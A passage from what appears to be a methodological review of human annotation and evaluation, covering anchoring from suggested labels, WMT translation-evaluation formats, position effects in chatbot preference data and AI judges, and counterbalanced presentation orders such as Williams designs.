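In a case study of the annotation tool *Pearmut* (2026), a slider for translation quality had descriptions at 0%, 33% and 66%, from nonsense to middling. Such descriptions can help annotators use the scale in the same way, but they may also draw scores towards the marked points, which would hide small differences between translations. A project could look for clusters of scores at 33% and 66% and check whether they disappear for annotators who see no markers.

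### Remedies

The safest remedy is to have annotators record a judgment before they see the suggestion. The suggestion then can't anchor their first answer, and a second answer, given after they see it, shows how often it led them to correct a mistake or make one. This saves no time, so it suits projects that use suggestions to check judgments rather than to speed up annotation.

Showing the suggestion later may help less than having annotators commit to an answer first. In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) asked 289 people to estimate quantities such as the length of the Nile, and showed them a misleading number either before or after some background information. They report weaker anchoring when the number came afterwards. But they give the difference as 0.52 standard deviations, while their means and standard deviations imply about 0.79, and they share their pre-registered plan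 only on request. The finding is unconfirmed and concerns general knowledge rather than annotation. Even the people who saw the number later had not committed to an estimate before seeing it.

Showing suggestions to only some annotators costs less than withholding them from everyone. If a random fifth of annotators work without suggestions, the project can use their labels to measure agreement and score the system, while the others benefit from any time saved. Schroeder and colleagues could detect the influence of suggestions only because they had such a group. Comparing the two groups measures the bias but doesn't remove it from the assisted labels.

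Planting wrong suggestions can identify annotators who copy them. Out of 20, someone like Riley and colleagues' most trusting translator would keep about 16, while an average colleague on Chinese–English would keep two or three. But visible mistakes can also affect trust in the good suggestions, so the checks can change the behaviour they measure. In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, annotators accepted 84% of the tool's marks in documents just before a damaged translation and 73% in those just after, though this may be healthy caution.

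Berzak and colleagues propose showing annotators only the labels that several parsers agree on and leaving the rest blank. This targets the suggestions that did the most harm in their experiment, but it cannot catch mistakes that the parsers share.

A project can measure the effect of suggested labels by taking a sample of pairs and suggesting Response A to a random half of the annotators and Response B to the other half. This works for preference tasks, which often have no wrong answer to plant as a test. Suppose 60% choose A when the screen suggests A, and 45% choose it when the screen suggests B. In log-odds these are 0.41 and −0.20. Half the difference, 0.30, is the effect of the suggestion, and half the sum, 0.10, is the preference for A without a suggestion, equivalent to about 53% choosing A. This assumes that both suggestions have equally strong effects. The sample should be small,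 because annotators who notice that the suggestions are random will start to ignore them.

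## Human evaluation of machine translation and generated text

Researchers enter translation systems in an annual contest run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The systems translate the same texts, and people judge the results. The organisers have changed the format several times, and each change altered which other texts could influence a judgment.

| Format | What can influence one judgment | What can influence a system's final score |
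|---|---|---|
| Rank five translations on one screen | Place on the screen, contrast with the other four | Which systems shared its screens |
| Choose between two, side by side | Side and reading order, the annotator's previous choice | Which opponents it met |
| Score one at a time from 0 to 100 | Place in the sequence, the previous item and its score, drift | Who scored it, and what else they scored |

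The last column describes composition effects, which come from the mix of items rather than their order. A system compared with weak rivals can get an inflated score even if order has no effect on annotators, so shuffling the items within a task does not remove these effects.

### Five translations on one screen

Until 2016, WMT's official results came from ranking. Annotators saw a source sentence, a human reference translation and five competing translations, and ranked the five from best to worst, with ties allowed. Each screen produced ten pairwise comparisons, and a system's score was the share of its comparisons that it won or tied.

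In *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011) pointed out that this score depends on a system's opponents. To catch careless annotators, the organisers sometimes included the reference among the five translations, and it won or tied about 96% of its comparisons. Systems compared with the reference more often would therefore lose more often.

The effect was probably small. In the English–German contest, the reference was one of a system's four opponents on roughly 19% to 26% of its screens. A system that wins or ties 60% of comparisons with other systems and 10% with the reference would score 57.6% at the low end of that range and 56.8% at the high end. This difference could reverse the order of two close systems but would hardly lift a poor system above a good one. Systems that were compared with the reference more often had lower scores in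 four language pairs and higher scores in the other four.

Bojar and colleagues describe how the organisers chose the five translations but not how they ordered them on the screen. In one of their examples, two systems had produced the same Czech sentence, and the same annotator ranked the two copies second and fifth on one occasion, and fifth and fourth on another. Either carelessness or position could explain these differences. Over many screens, identical translations would provide a clean test of position, as the identical stockings did.

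Five translations are also a lot to keep in mind. After excluding comparisons with the reference, Bojar and colleagues found reasonable agreement between annotators only for sentences of up to about ten words, and half of the sentences had 20 or more. They recommended showing fewer translations at once, but this does not guarantee agreement. When six people compared two systems on 63 sentences, all six gave the same answer in only 24% of cases.

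Lopez (2012), in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, showed that uneven opponents could produce a wrong ranking even if annotators never made a mistake. Suppose system A is always better than B, B than C, and C than D. If B is compared three times with A and once each with C and D, it wins two of its five comparisons. If C is compared once each with A and B and twice with D, it wins two of four. C then ranks above B, with a win rate of 50% against 40%, although B is always better than C.

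Lopez then checked 25 ranking tasks from 2010 and 2011. Sixteen contained cycles, in which system A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, so no ranking could agree with every result. He proposed choosing the ranking that contradicts the fewest judgments. His rankings left 396 contradictions across all the tasks, compared with 1,140 for the official method. His method minimises contradictions by design, so the lower count doesn't make its rankings more accurate. The cycles are weak evidence of context effects, because annotators compared different pairs of systems on different sentences, and chance alone can produce a cycle when the results are close.

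The ten comparisons from one screen also provide less information than ten separate ones. If an annotator misreads one translation, perhaps because it came last, the mistake can affect all four comparisons that involve it.

### One translation at a time

In 2017, WMT switched to direct assessment, in which annotators score each translation separately on a slider from 0 to 100. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) traces the change and its consequences. Scoring translations separately removed the effect of screen position and the direct contrast with competing translations. But annotators now scored about 100 translations in a row, which exposed their scores to the carry-over between successive items that Mathur and colleagues found in translation scoring.

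Separate scores also make an annotator's strictness matter. On a shared screen, a harsh annotator is harsh to all five systems, but a harsh score on a slider may affect only one. WMT therefore standardized the scores by subtracting the average of all the scores an annotator gave and dividing by their standard deviation. Knowles gives an example of how this can bring back the influence of rivals:

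| Scores in one task | Standardized value of a score of 50 |
|---|---|
| 25, 50, 50, 75 | 0 |
| 0, 25, 50, 75 | +0.39 |
| 25, 50, 75, 100 | −0.39 |

Lowering the 50 is sensible if the annotator in the last row is generous, but unfair to the system that scored 50 if that annotator received better translations. The scores alone are not enough to tell which is true. This ambiguity mattered little in the early years, because almost every task included translations from every system.

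### Sentences in their documents

Annotators who judge sentences in isolation cannot see when one contradicts the sentence before it. In 2018, Läubli and colleagues found that people preferred human translations to machine translations more strongly when they judged whole documents than when they judged isolated sentences. From 2019, WMT had some annotators read a document translated by one system from beginning to end, scoring each sentence as they went. This gave them the missing context, but a task of about 100 sentences could fit only a few documents and often could not include every system.

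Knowles tested how this affected the rankings by removing some of the scores, recalculating the rankings and counting how often the groups of significantly different systems changed. If standardizing corrected only for strictness, removing one system's scores should not change how the others compare.

| Scores removed | Groups changed, isolated sentences | Groups changed, sentences in documents |
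|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 1 of 21 rankings | 12 of 25 |
| Lowest-ranked system | 3 of 21 | 10 of 25 |
| Highest-ranked system | 1 of 21 | 10 of 25 |

The rankings came from different years and language pairs, so the columns differ in more than document context, and many of the changes were small. But the gap is wide, and it persisted when Knowles lowered the human translations' scores instead of removing them, which kept the amount of data the same. In the 2020 English–German contest, one system went from significantly worse than a rival to significantly better as Knowles lowered those scores further, although neither system's raw scores had changed.

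When annotators score whole documents, carry-over also exaggerates the differences between systems, though it doesn't change their order. Suppose each score shifts by a fraction β of the distance between the previous score and the average. Inside a document, the previous sentence comes from the same system, so these shifts build up instead of cancelling out, and the scores of a system that deserves to be q points above average approach q/(1 − β) points above it. Differences between systems grow by about 3% with β = 0.03, the value for Mathur and colleagues' more accurate workers, and by nearly a quarter with β = 0.19, the value for workers who failed the quality checks.

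One solution is to give each annotator every system's version of the same document. This makes the comparison fairer, but Knowles warns that the repetition could tire annotators, and it again encourages them to compare versions. Another is to have all annotators score a common set of translations first, and use those scores to measure how strict each annotator is. This works only if annotators are as strict with the common set as with the rest of their work.

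### Marking the errors first

By 2022, WMT was using two formats, direct assessment against a reference and direct assessment combined with a second quality scale (Haddow, Knowles and colleagues, 2022). *20 Years of WMT* (Koehn, 2025), a November 2025 review of the contest's history, lists error-span annotation last. In this format, people mark faulty words before they score, as in Zouhar and colleagues' experiment.

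When annotators mark the errors in a translation, they can base its score on those errors, so they may rely less on the translation they saw before. But they still score items one after another, so carry-over and drift remain possible. The marks can also anchor their judgments, especially if a tool filled them in beforehand.

### Stories, summaries and chatbot responses

Generated stories have no source text to check against, so raters depend more on whatever else they have read. Karpinska and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers and English teachers to rate stories written by people and by a language model. The crowd workers' ratings did not distinguish the two when they saw each story separately, but did better when they saw a machine's story beside a human one. The contrast that WMT had tried to remove was useful here because the human stories showed workers what a good story looked like.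 A model's average rating therefore also depends on which other stories raters see, and two studies could report different ratings for the same model merely because only one of them showed human stories alongside.

Readers can allow for order effects only if papers describe how annotators saw the texts. Karpinska and colleagues surveyed 45 papers on generating stories and other open-ended text, and found that most left out important details of their crowdsourcing tasks. This makes it hard to tell how often researchers randomize order, since some may do so without reporting it. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) similarly complain in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* that two influential papers on training language models with human preferences say little about the design of their annotation interfaces.

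Their own study suggests that such details matter. Six trained annotators first picked the best of five summaries, then used a new interface to rank as many of the top summaries as they wished. Agreement fell from an average kappa of 0.59 to 0.46. The task and the interface changed together, and the annotators had used the old interface for at least six months, so it is unclear whether ranking caused the fall. Agreement recovered to 0.52 in the last 100 annotations, which suggests that unfamiliarity caused part of the fall.

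*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025, CoMeDi workshop) compared ratings with preferences more directly. Thirty-three computer science students judged pairs of chatbot responses to 720 prompts. They rated each response separately from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the two. Two students judged each item in both formats.

| | Separate ratings | Direct preferences |
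|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the scores given (weighted kappa) | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Both students favour the same response, or both favour neither | 54% | 59% |
| Agreement on which response is better (weighted kappa) | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The first row compares a response's quality with the difference between two responses. The other rows are fairer because they convert each student's two ratings into a preference. In those rows the formats are about equal, even though the students didn't have to say which response they preferred when they rated them.

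The experiment can also be used to check for position effects. Students chose Response A in 43% of cases and Response B in 37%. Dsouza and Kovatchev attribute the gap to quality, because when students rated the responses separately, Response A received the top score 23% of the time and Response B 16%. These separate ratings are better evidence than the helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2-Preference, which annotators gave while seeing both responses, but they show only that quality explains some of the gap. Dsouza and Kovatchev reshuffled the items between tasks but do not mention swapping the two responses, so a small position effect could remain.

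Dsouza and Kovatchev found that a student's ratings and direct preferences favored the same answer only 60% of the time. They conclude that the two formats may measure different things. But nobody did the same task twice, so some of the mismatch may be ordinary inconsistency.

### Is comparison more reliable than rating?

Many researchers prefer comparisons because they expect people to agree more about which of two texts is better than about how good each one is. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FiRE*, had three annotators compare pairs of translations for faithfulness, fluency, style and overall quality, and report kappas between 0.57 and 0.81. They attribute this agreement to the pairwise format and its explicit criteria. But they also trained the annotators in several pilot rounds and did not have them rate the same translations one at a time, so these figures cannot show how much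 the format helped.

Position bias can even produce high agreement. Suppose that two responses are equally good and everyone has a 73% chance of choosing the first (δ = 1). Two annotators who see the same order will agree 61% of the time, while two who see opposite orders will agree only 39% of the time. A project that shows everyone the same order would therefore look more reliable than one that randomizes. Having all annotators rate items in the same sequence can similarly inflate agreement, because they share carry-over effects.

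Comparing translations side by side removes most of the effect of a changing standard. Suppose an annotator who rates translations separately becomes six points more generous during a session. They might give 70 to a translation worth 70 at the start and 73 to one worth 67 at the end, so the worse translation gets the higher score. If they had seen both on one screen, they would have applied the same standard to both. But comparison adds a position effect, which separate ratings do not have.

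Side-by-side comparisons are more reliable than separate ratings if position sways annotators' choices less than their standards shift as they rate. A project could test this by having the same people judge the same items twice in each format, swapping the two responses for the second comparison and reshuffling the items for the second round of ratings. The better format for that project would be the one in which the preferred response changed for fewer pairs.

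## Position effects in preference data for language models

Whether people should compare responses or rate them separately depends partly on how strongly position affects their choices. Several studies of chatbot responses have measured this effect, though most did so only to check data collected for another purpose. The effects are mostly small and do not all favour the same position.

### The human measurements

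In *PRISM-X*, 530 people from the original PRISM study returned to talk to four chatbots side by side for at least two minutes. They then ranked the chatbots and repeated this for three other topics. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is more than four times the size of HelpSteer2-Preference and uses the same scale. In *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), people compared answers in ten Indian languages on their phones. In *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), crowd workers and a smaller group of experts compared answers that GPT-4 had written, many with deliberate mistakes.

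*Same Words, Different Judgments* had people read or listen to two responses, one after the other. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) reanalysed people's choices from three datasets.

| Study | Task | Sample | Order | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PRISM-X* | Rank four chatbots | 530 people, four trials each | Random | How often each panel ranked best | 24.1%, 23.2%, 24.1%, 28.6%, from left to right |
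| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Choose between two, no ties | 9,125 pairs | Possibly uneven | Share of pairs | Response 1: 36.5%; Response 2: 41.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3 | Choose between two, no ties | 40,476 pairs | Possibly uneven | Mean from −3 to 3, positive for Response 2 | −0.003 |
| Watts and colleagues | Choose between two, or a tie | 21,690 comparisons, three people each | Each model equally often A and B; some pairs in both orders | Swap consistency and position share | Over 90%; no particular lean |
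| Wu and Aji, crowd workers | Choose between two, or a tie | 377 people, 5,280 comparisons | Every pair in both orders | Position share | Conflicting descriptions |
| Wu and Aji, experts | Choose between two, or a tie | 20 people, 200 comparisons | A sample of the same comparisons | Position share | Second answer favoured |
| *Same Words, Different Judgments* | Rate two in succession | 94 people, 100 prompts | Counterbalanced | Rating from 1 to 100 | Second response rated higher |
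| Wedgwood and colleagues | Earlier human choices | 27,734 pairs | Shuffled after people had chosen | Share of pairs | Almost exactly 50% each |

The 50% figure in the last row is not evidence about position, because Wedgwood and colleagues randomly relabelled the two responses in each pair as A and B when they merged the datasets. Even if every person had originally chosen the response on the left, about half of those responses would have become B.

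### What the shares of choices show

The PRISM-X result is the easiest to interpret because the order was random, so each panel should have been ranked best in 25% of trials if position had no effect. Only the rightmost panel clearly differed from that rate. Its odds of being ranked best were 1.19 times those of the leftmost panel (p = 0.006), which is a position term of about 0.17. Between two equally good chatbots, that advantage would produce a 54% to 46% split. The two middle panels together were ranked best in 47.3% of trials, so there was no sign of the preference for the middle that Christenfeld found on supermarket shelves. The pattern looks more like a weaker version of the preference for the rightmost item in the stockings study.

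This effect is small, but so are many of the differences that researchers want to measure. Two of the study's chatbots were versions of the same model that the researchers had trained on PRISM preferences, one on everyone's preferences together and the other with an adjustment for each person. Their odds of being ranked first were 1.6 and 1.7 times those of the original model, so they differed from each other by about 6%. If one of them had always been on the right, the effect of its position would have been about three times as large as the difference between them.

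*PRISM-X* suggests that the preference for chatbots on the right reflects how people who read from left to right distribute their attention. But people ranked the chatbots only after talking to them, and they could choose which to talk to first. Anyone who worked from left to right would have talked to the rightmost chatbot last, so recency could also explain the result. The researchers recorded which chatbot each person addressed first and which opening response they liked best before the conversations diverged. If the rightmost opening response was already more popular, the order of the conversations cannot fully explain the preference.

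Some people may also favor one panel while others favor another, and these preferences could cancel out in the overall shares. Each trial showed the chatbots in only one arrangement, but each person ranked them four times, which allows a partial check. If position had no influence, a person would have a 1.6% chance of ranking the same panel best every time, so about 8 of the 530 people would do so. A much larger number would show that some people habitually favor one panel, even if the overall shares look balanced.

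The two HelpSteer datasets are harder to interpret because stronger models may have supplied the response in one position more often. HelpSteer3 combines subsets that lean in opposite directions, so its overall mean of almost zero doesn't rule out a problem. The last column of the next table shows each mean divided by its standard error, treating the pairs as independent. Values above about 2 or below about -2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

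| Data | Pairs | Mean preference | Mean divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, general | 18,638 | 0.030 | 2.0 |
| HelpSteer3, science and mathematics | 4,918 | 0.023 | 0.8 |
| HelpSteer3, code | 8,857 | −0.128 | −6.3 |
| HelpSteer3, languages other than English | 8,063 | 0.042 | 2.2 |
| HelpSteer3, all | 40,476 | −0.003 | −0.3 |
| HelpSteer2 | 9,125 | 0.065 | 3.6 |

In HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues describe the position bias as low because each mean is small compared with the standard deviation of about 2. This shows that any position effect accounts for little of the variation between pairs, but there could still be one. The code labels cluster around −2 and 2 ("better" in either direction), so a mean of −0.128 corresponds to a lead for Response 1 of roughly six percentage points, about as large as Response 2's lead in HelpSteer2.

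The same company supplied the annotators for code, science and general questions, so a habit it taught all of them would not explain why only the code preferences leaned towards Response 1. The programmers may have worked differently, or a model that was good at code may have appeared as Response 1 more often. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by comparing, for each pair of models, how often one beat the other from each position.

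*PRIMEAPE* has the same difficulty with a much bigger imbalance. Its human annotators preferred Response A in 58% to 64% of untied judgments on four of five criteria, including overall quality. If position caused this, it would be one of the largest effects in any of these studies. But the researchers combined responses from five models into ten pairs for each prompt. If software makes such pairs from a fixed list, the first model on the list is always Response A. The figures are evidence of a position effect only if the better models were equally likely to be A or B.

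### What pairs in both orders add

Watts and colleagues repeated about 1,970 pairs, a tenth of their original set, with the answers swapped. The verdict stayed the same in over 90% of them on average. That is surprisingly high, given that people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their own choices only 68% of the time after three days.

Part of the reason is that each verdict was a majority vote of three people, which hides much of their individual inconsistency. If each person picks the better answer 86% of the time, ignoring ties, the majority will give the same verdict twice in about 90% of pairs, while a single person would do so in 76%.

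Many of the pairs were also uneven, because every model was compared with every other. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, which usually came near the top, were paired with small models that consistently came last. Position has little influence on such pairs. If one answer is better by two points, the majority verdict stays the same after the answers are swapped about 92% of the time, whether δ is 0 or 0.2. A consistency above 90% is good evidence that position rarely decided the outcome in this study, but it does not rule out a bias as large as the one in PRISM-X.

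Each model supplied Response A and Response B equally often, so the position share is useful here too. Watts and colleagues found no particular preference for either position. Together, the two measures make a strong shared bias unlikely, although both could miss opposite biases among the three people voting.

Wu and Aji had crowd workers judge every pair in both orders. This removes any imbalance in quality between the positions, so the share of choices going to each position should be a clean measure of position bias. They describe crowd workers as almost unbiased in the introduction but report a distinct and notable preference for the first answer in the analysis, and they give no percentage in either passage. With 5,280 comparisons, a preference of only two or three percentage points could be small but statistically significant, which might reconcile the two descriptions. Until the size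 is known, the result should not count as evidence for either a negligible bias or a substantial one.

Each crowd worker judged at most 20 of the 5,280 comparisons, so different people usually saw the two orders of a pair. Swap consistency would therefore be less informative here.

The experts favoured the second answer, but they judged only 200 comparisons. Even with no ties and no bias, one position would receive more than 57% of the choices by chance about one time in twenty. The experts also declared many ties, which leaves fewer choices and makes the share less certain. Their preference for the second answer is therefore weak evidence that expertise changes the direction of the effect. The experts and crowd workers may also have differed in other ways, and their verdicts agreed barely more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.08.

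### Whether the effect grows when responses are close

Even a constant position term, δ, implies that position changes more choices when the responses are similar in quality. δ itself might also grow in these cases, for example if people fall back on a habit when they cannot see a difference, but that is a separate question.

The labels in HelpSteer2 give a hint that this happens:

| Strength of the preference | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 2's share of the two |
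|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 14.8% | 18.5% | 56% |
| Better or much better | 21.7% | 23.1% | 52% |

Almost three-quarters of Response 2's lead comes from the slight preferences. If the lead arose only because stronger models supplied Response 2 more often, the imbalance would probably be at least as large among the clear preferences, because a much stronger model often wins clearly. But annotators could not declare a tie, so if those who saw no difference tended to choose the response they had read last, their choices would mostly be recorded as "slightly better".

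Forced choices cannot fully explain the gap in preferences. Before choosing, annotators scored each response for helpfulness and could give both the same score. Response 2 still scored higher in 39.3% of pairs and Response 1 in 33.9%, a gap as large as the one in the preferences.

Label strength is also a poor way to identify close pairs, because position may have influenced the label. For instance, a bias towards Response 2 could turn "Response 1 is better" into "Response 1 is slightly better". A sounder test would have one group of people rate each response on its own, and treat pairs with similar ratings as close. A second group would then compare the responses in random order. If δ is constant, the position share should rise as the ratings get closer, but only as much as σ(Δ + δ) predicts. A steeper rise would show that δ grows as well.

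### Responses that people hear

People can look back and forth between two written responses but must hear two spoken ones in succession. To see whether this matters, *Same Words, Different Judgments* randomly assigned people to text or audio versions of the same responses. Both groups received the responses one after the other and rated each on a slider with hidden numbers.

The second response scored an estimated 2.6 points higher on the 100-point scale (p = 0.012). This order effect did not differ detectably between listening and reading (p = 0.732). A later experiment with other synthetic voices also found no detectable difference between voices.

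This is reasonable evidence that showing responses one after another causes recency effects in text as well as speech. It is weaker evidence that the two effects are the same size, because the estimated effect is only 2.6 points and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 3.4 points more recency in text to 2.4 points less. The study had no group that saw the responses side by side, so it cannot show how much recency that layout would remove.

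The same 2.6-point shift in one rating might change the winner more often among listeners than among readers, because listeners' ratings were closer together. When people declared a winner, the median gap between their two ratings was 20 points for audio and 34 for text. Comparing how often each group chose the second response would test this.

Letting listeners replay the first response did not eliminate the order effect. They returned to the first clip after hearing the second in 214 of 920 trials. The effect might have been larger without replays, but comparing trials with and without them would not settle the question, because listeners chose when to replay and may have done so mainly when the responses were close.

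The result fits the sensation-weighting model, in which the second of two good items has an advantage when it is weighted more heavily. Typical ratings were about 75 for audio and 69 for text, which may have been above what people considered ordinary for a chatbot. A researcher could test this explanation by splitting the pairs by average rating and checking whether the second response's advantage shrinks or reverses when both responses are poor.

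### Comparison with AI judges

*PRISM-X* compares people and AI judges most directly, because it repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant. Each simulated user had the participant's background and stated values, and ranked the four chatbots, which were presented in random order.

| Who ranked the chatbots | First position ranked best | Last position ranked best | Odds of last relative to first |
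|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.1% | 28.6% | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o, reading the participant's conversations | 33.8% | 15.0% | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 44.9% | 7.2% | 0.16 |

The simulated users' bias was much stronger than people's and went in the opposite direction. Much of the difference may come from the format, since people saw four panels on a screen while GPT-4o received the conversations as one long text. Despite this bias, the simulated users ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order overall as people did. They were much worse at predicting individuals' choices. They picked the participant's favourite in 40.1% of trials when they read that person's conversations and in 32.3% when they held their own conversations, compared with 25% for random guessing.

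AI judges do not all favour the first position. Wedgwood and colleagues gave the shuffled pairs to more recent models, and in this case the order was the one the judges saw. GPT-5.1 chose the second response in 53.1% of pairs, Gemini 3 Flash in 52.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 61.2%. The GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash shares are no further from 50% than some of the human shares. *PRIMEAPE*, by contrast, found that judges favoured the first position, though the effect varied across criteria and languages.

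Comparisons between people and AI judges can mislead if they confuse position share with swap consistency. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues call a gap of 5.1 percentage points among human annotators small compared with a position bias of 25% to 75% in AI judges. These figures measure different things, because the human figure is the difference between two shares, while the AI figures come from tests in which judges saw each pair in both orders.

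*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) shows that position bias can vary widely even among AI judges doing similar tasks. Across 27 runs in which language models chose between two texts, they picked the first text between 10.9% and 92.3% of the time. Order decided the outcome for 8% to 84% of items, with a median of 40%. In two runs of the same task on the same day, GPT-3.5 picked the first text 11% of the time and then 49%. A project that combines human and AI labels therefore cannot assume that one position term fits both, or that an AI judge's position term stays the same between runs.

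## Randomizing and counterbalancing the order of presentation

A project can protect its data from position effects by showing each item equally often in each position. It does not need to know which position its annotators favour.

Randomizing leaves the order of presentation to chance. For example, software might flip a coin to decide which of two responses goes on the left. Each response then comes first half the time on average, but one may still come first more often in a particular dataset. Counterbalancing fixes the numbers in advance so that each response comes first in exactly half of its comparisons.

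Counterbalancing removes only the imbalances that its designer thought of. If a project shows chatbot A first on every odd-numbered prompt, each chatbot comes first equally often, but the odd-numbered prompts may be harder. A random order has no systematic link with difficulty, topic or anything else. A project can get both equal counts and a random order by shuffling its prompts and then showing A first on the first half of the shuffled list. Both methods keep position bias from helping one item more than another, but the bias remains in individual labels, where it may harm a reward model.

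### What a chance imbalance costs

Suppose that two equally good chatbots, A and B, meet in 100 comparisons, and that whichever comes first wins 52.5% of the time (δ = 0.1). The coin flips happen to put A first 55 times. A's expected win rate is then

0.55 × 52.5% + 0.45 × 47.5% = 50.25%.

The imbalance raises A's win rate by a quarter of a percentage point. The sampling error of a win rate based on 100 comparisons is about five points, or 20 times as much. A split of 55 to 45 is fairly typical, since the standard deviation of the number of times A comes first is five.

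Collecting more data doesn't change this ratio, because the typical imbalance and the sampling error shrink at the same rate. With a bias of this size, exact counterbalancing improves precision by as much as collecting 0.25% more comparisons. The gain is larger when the bias is stronger. If the first response won 75% of the time, as it does with some AI judges, counterbalancing would improve precision by as much as collecting a third more comparisons.

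Exact balance also helps when a project has only a few comparisons of each kind. If two models are compared four times in random order, there is a one in eight chance that the same model comes first every time.

Order has to be balanced within the comparisons of interest, such as each pair of models. In the Indian-language study, Watts and colleagues showed each model's outputs equally often as Response A and Response B, but this doesn't by itself balance the order within each pair. A model could still always appear first against a second model and always second against a third. With δ at 0.2, it would then win 55% of its comparisons with the second model and 45% with the third, even if all three were equally good.

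### A separate draw for each annotator

Many projects have several people judge each pair and keep the majority's choice. The software should then draw a new order for each person. Suppose that the responses are equally good and each of five annotators picks the first one with probability 0.55. If all five see the same order, the majority picks the first response with probability

10(0.55)³(0.45)² + 5(0.55)⁴(0.45) + (0.55)⁵ ≈ 0.593.

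Voting has nearly doubled the advantage of coming first, from 5 points to 9.3. With 25 annotators, the first response would win about 69% of the time. Extra annotators normally cancel out each other's mistakes, but here their mistakes tend to favor the first response.

| Order seen by five annotators | Chance that the majority picks A |
|---|---|
| All see A first | 59.3% |
| Three see A first, two see B first | 51.9% |
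| A separate coin flip for each | 50% on average |

If the software randomizes the order only once per pair, so that every annotator sees the same order, the majority labels for close pairs depend more on that order than any single annotator's label would. This is easy to miss because each model still comes first about half the time across the dataset, so its overall win rate looks fair.

*DARC* (2026), a study of language models that accounts for disagreement between users, used five annotators per item and randomized the order separately for each annotator and each comparison. *WorldJen* (2026), which compares video generators, randomized the sides independently for every pair, and *SIPO* (2025), which trains image generators on preferences, did so for every sample before taking a majority vote. Neither description specifies whether the order was randomized once for all annotators or separately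 for each one.

When annotators see responses in different orders, the project has to convert their answers from positions back to responses before measuring agreement. Otherwise, two people who prefer the same response will appear to disagree if one saw it as A and the other as B. *Same Words, Different Judgments* reports that agreement calculated from the raw labels was 0.01 for audio and 0.03 for text, where 0 means chance, and attributes these low values to its counterbalanced order.

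### Showing one annotator both orders

A project can counterbalance a pair by showing the two orders to different annotators or both orders to the same annotator. *balanced.pcdesign*, a function for the statistical software R, supports the first method by producing two lists of the same pairs, with the order within each pair reversed in the second. Its instructions are to give each list to the same number of people and reshuffle the pairs for each person.

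Showing one person both orders also measures that person's swap consistency, which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calls "order consistency". It interprets a low value as a sign of satisficing, anchoring or failure to do the task properly, although ordinary inconsistency also lowers the value.

The drawback is that annotators may remember their first answer. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, asked people to reproduce an answer they had given about 20 minutes and 127 questions earlier. Sixty percent could, and the researchers estimated that 17% of these relied on memory, while the rest had the same opinion or guessed correctly. Longer gaps within the survey did not reduce memory, nor did a one-minute task meant to interfere with it. Rettig, Blom and Höhne (2023), in *Memory Effects*, found that people were more likely to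 reproduce extreme answers. Annotators might similarly remember the pairs where they called one response much better.

According to Schwarz and colleagues, van Meurs and Saris estimated in 1990 that memory effects would disappear after 24 minutes if the intervening questions were on similar subjects, and after 80 minutes if they were not. Annotators judge many similar pairs in a row, so they may forget their choices fairly quickly. But a memorable chatbot response could be easier to recognize than a point on a survey scale.

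Memory makes counterbalancing incomplete. Suppose that annotators choose the first of two equal responses 55% of the time, and that on the second showing 20% of them remember their choice and repeat it. Those who saw A first choose it 55% of the time. When they see the pair again with B first, they choose A with probability

0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 55% = 47%.

A's average is 51% instead of 50%. Swap consistency also rises from about 50% to 60%, which makes people's preferences look more stable than they are. To cancel the extra percentage point, the project can put A first for half of the annotators and B first for the others the first time they see the pair. It can also analyse the first showings separately, since memory cannot have affected them.

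A longer gap between the two presentations should help too. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate the same pairs again in reverse order after a substantial delay, and describes their ratings as highly stable. But they were rating how similar two responses were, which gave them little reason to favour either position.

### Ordering four items

Four items can appear in 24 different orders, and a small project may not have enough annotators to use them all equally. A Latin square needs only four orders. Each item appears once in every order and once in every place. The simplest way to build one is to move the first item to the end each time:

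ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC.

This balances the effect of an item's place in the sequence but not the effect of the item before it. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* illustrates the problem with this square, in which B comes immediately after A in three of the four orders and never immediately after C or D. If A is so good that it lowers the next item's score by six points, B loses 4.5 points on average while C and D lose nothing.

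Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, described designs that balance both the position of each item and which item comes immediately before it. For four items, a Williams design can start with the order A, B, D, C. Each of the other three orders replaces every letter in the previous order with the next letter of the alphabet, with D going back to A.

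| Order | Which item follows which |
|---|---|
| ABDC | A→B, B→D, D→C |
| BCAD | B→C, C→A, A→D |
| CDBA | C→D, D→B, B→A |
| DACB | D→A, A→C, C→B |

The right-hand column contains all 12 possible ordered pairs exactly once, and each letter still appears once in every position. The design works because the steps between letters in the first order are all different sizes. If we count forward through the letters and return to A after D, A to B is one step, B to D is two, and D to C is three. Shifting every letter forward to make the other orders means that each step size occurs once from every letter.

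In this design B, C and D each follow A once, so each loses 1.5 points on average. The comparison between them is now fair, but A still has a 1.5-point advantage over each of them because it never follows itself. Penn State describes a design that corrects this by repeating the last item in each order, but that would be awkward in an annotation task because people would notice they were rating the same response twice in a row.

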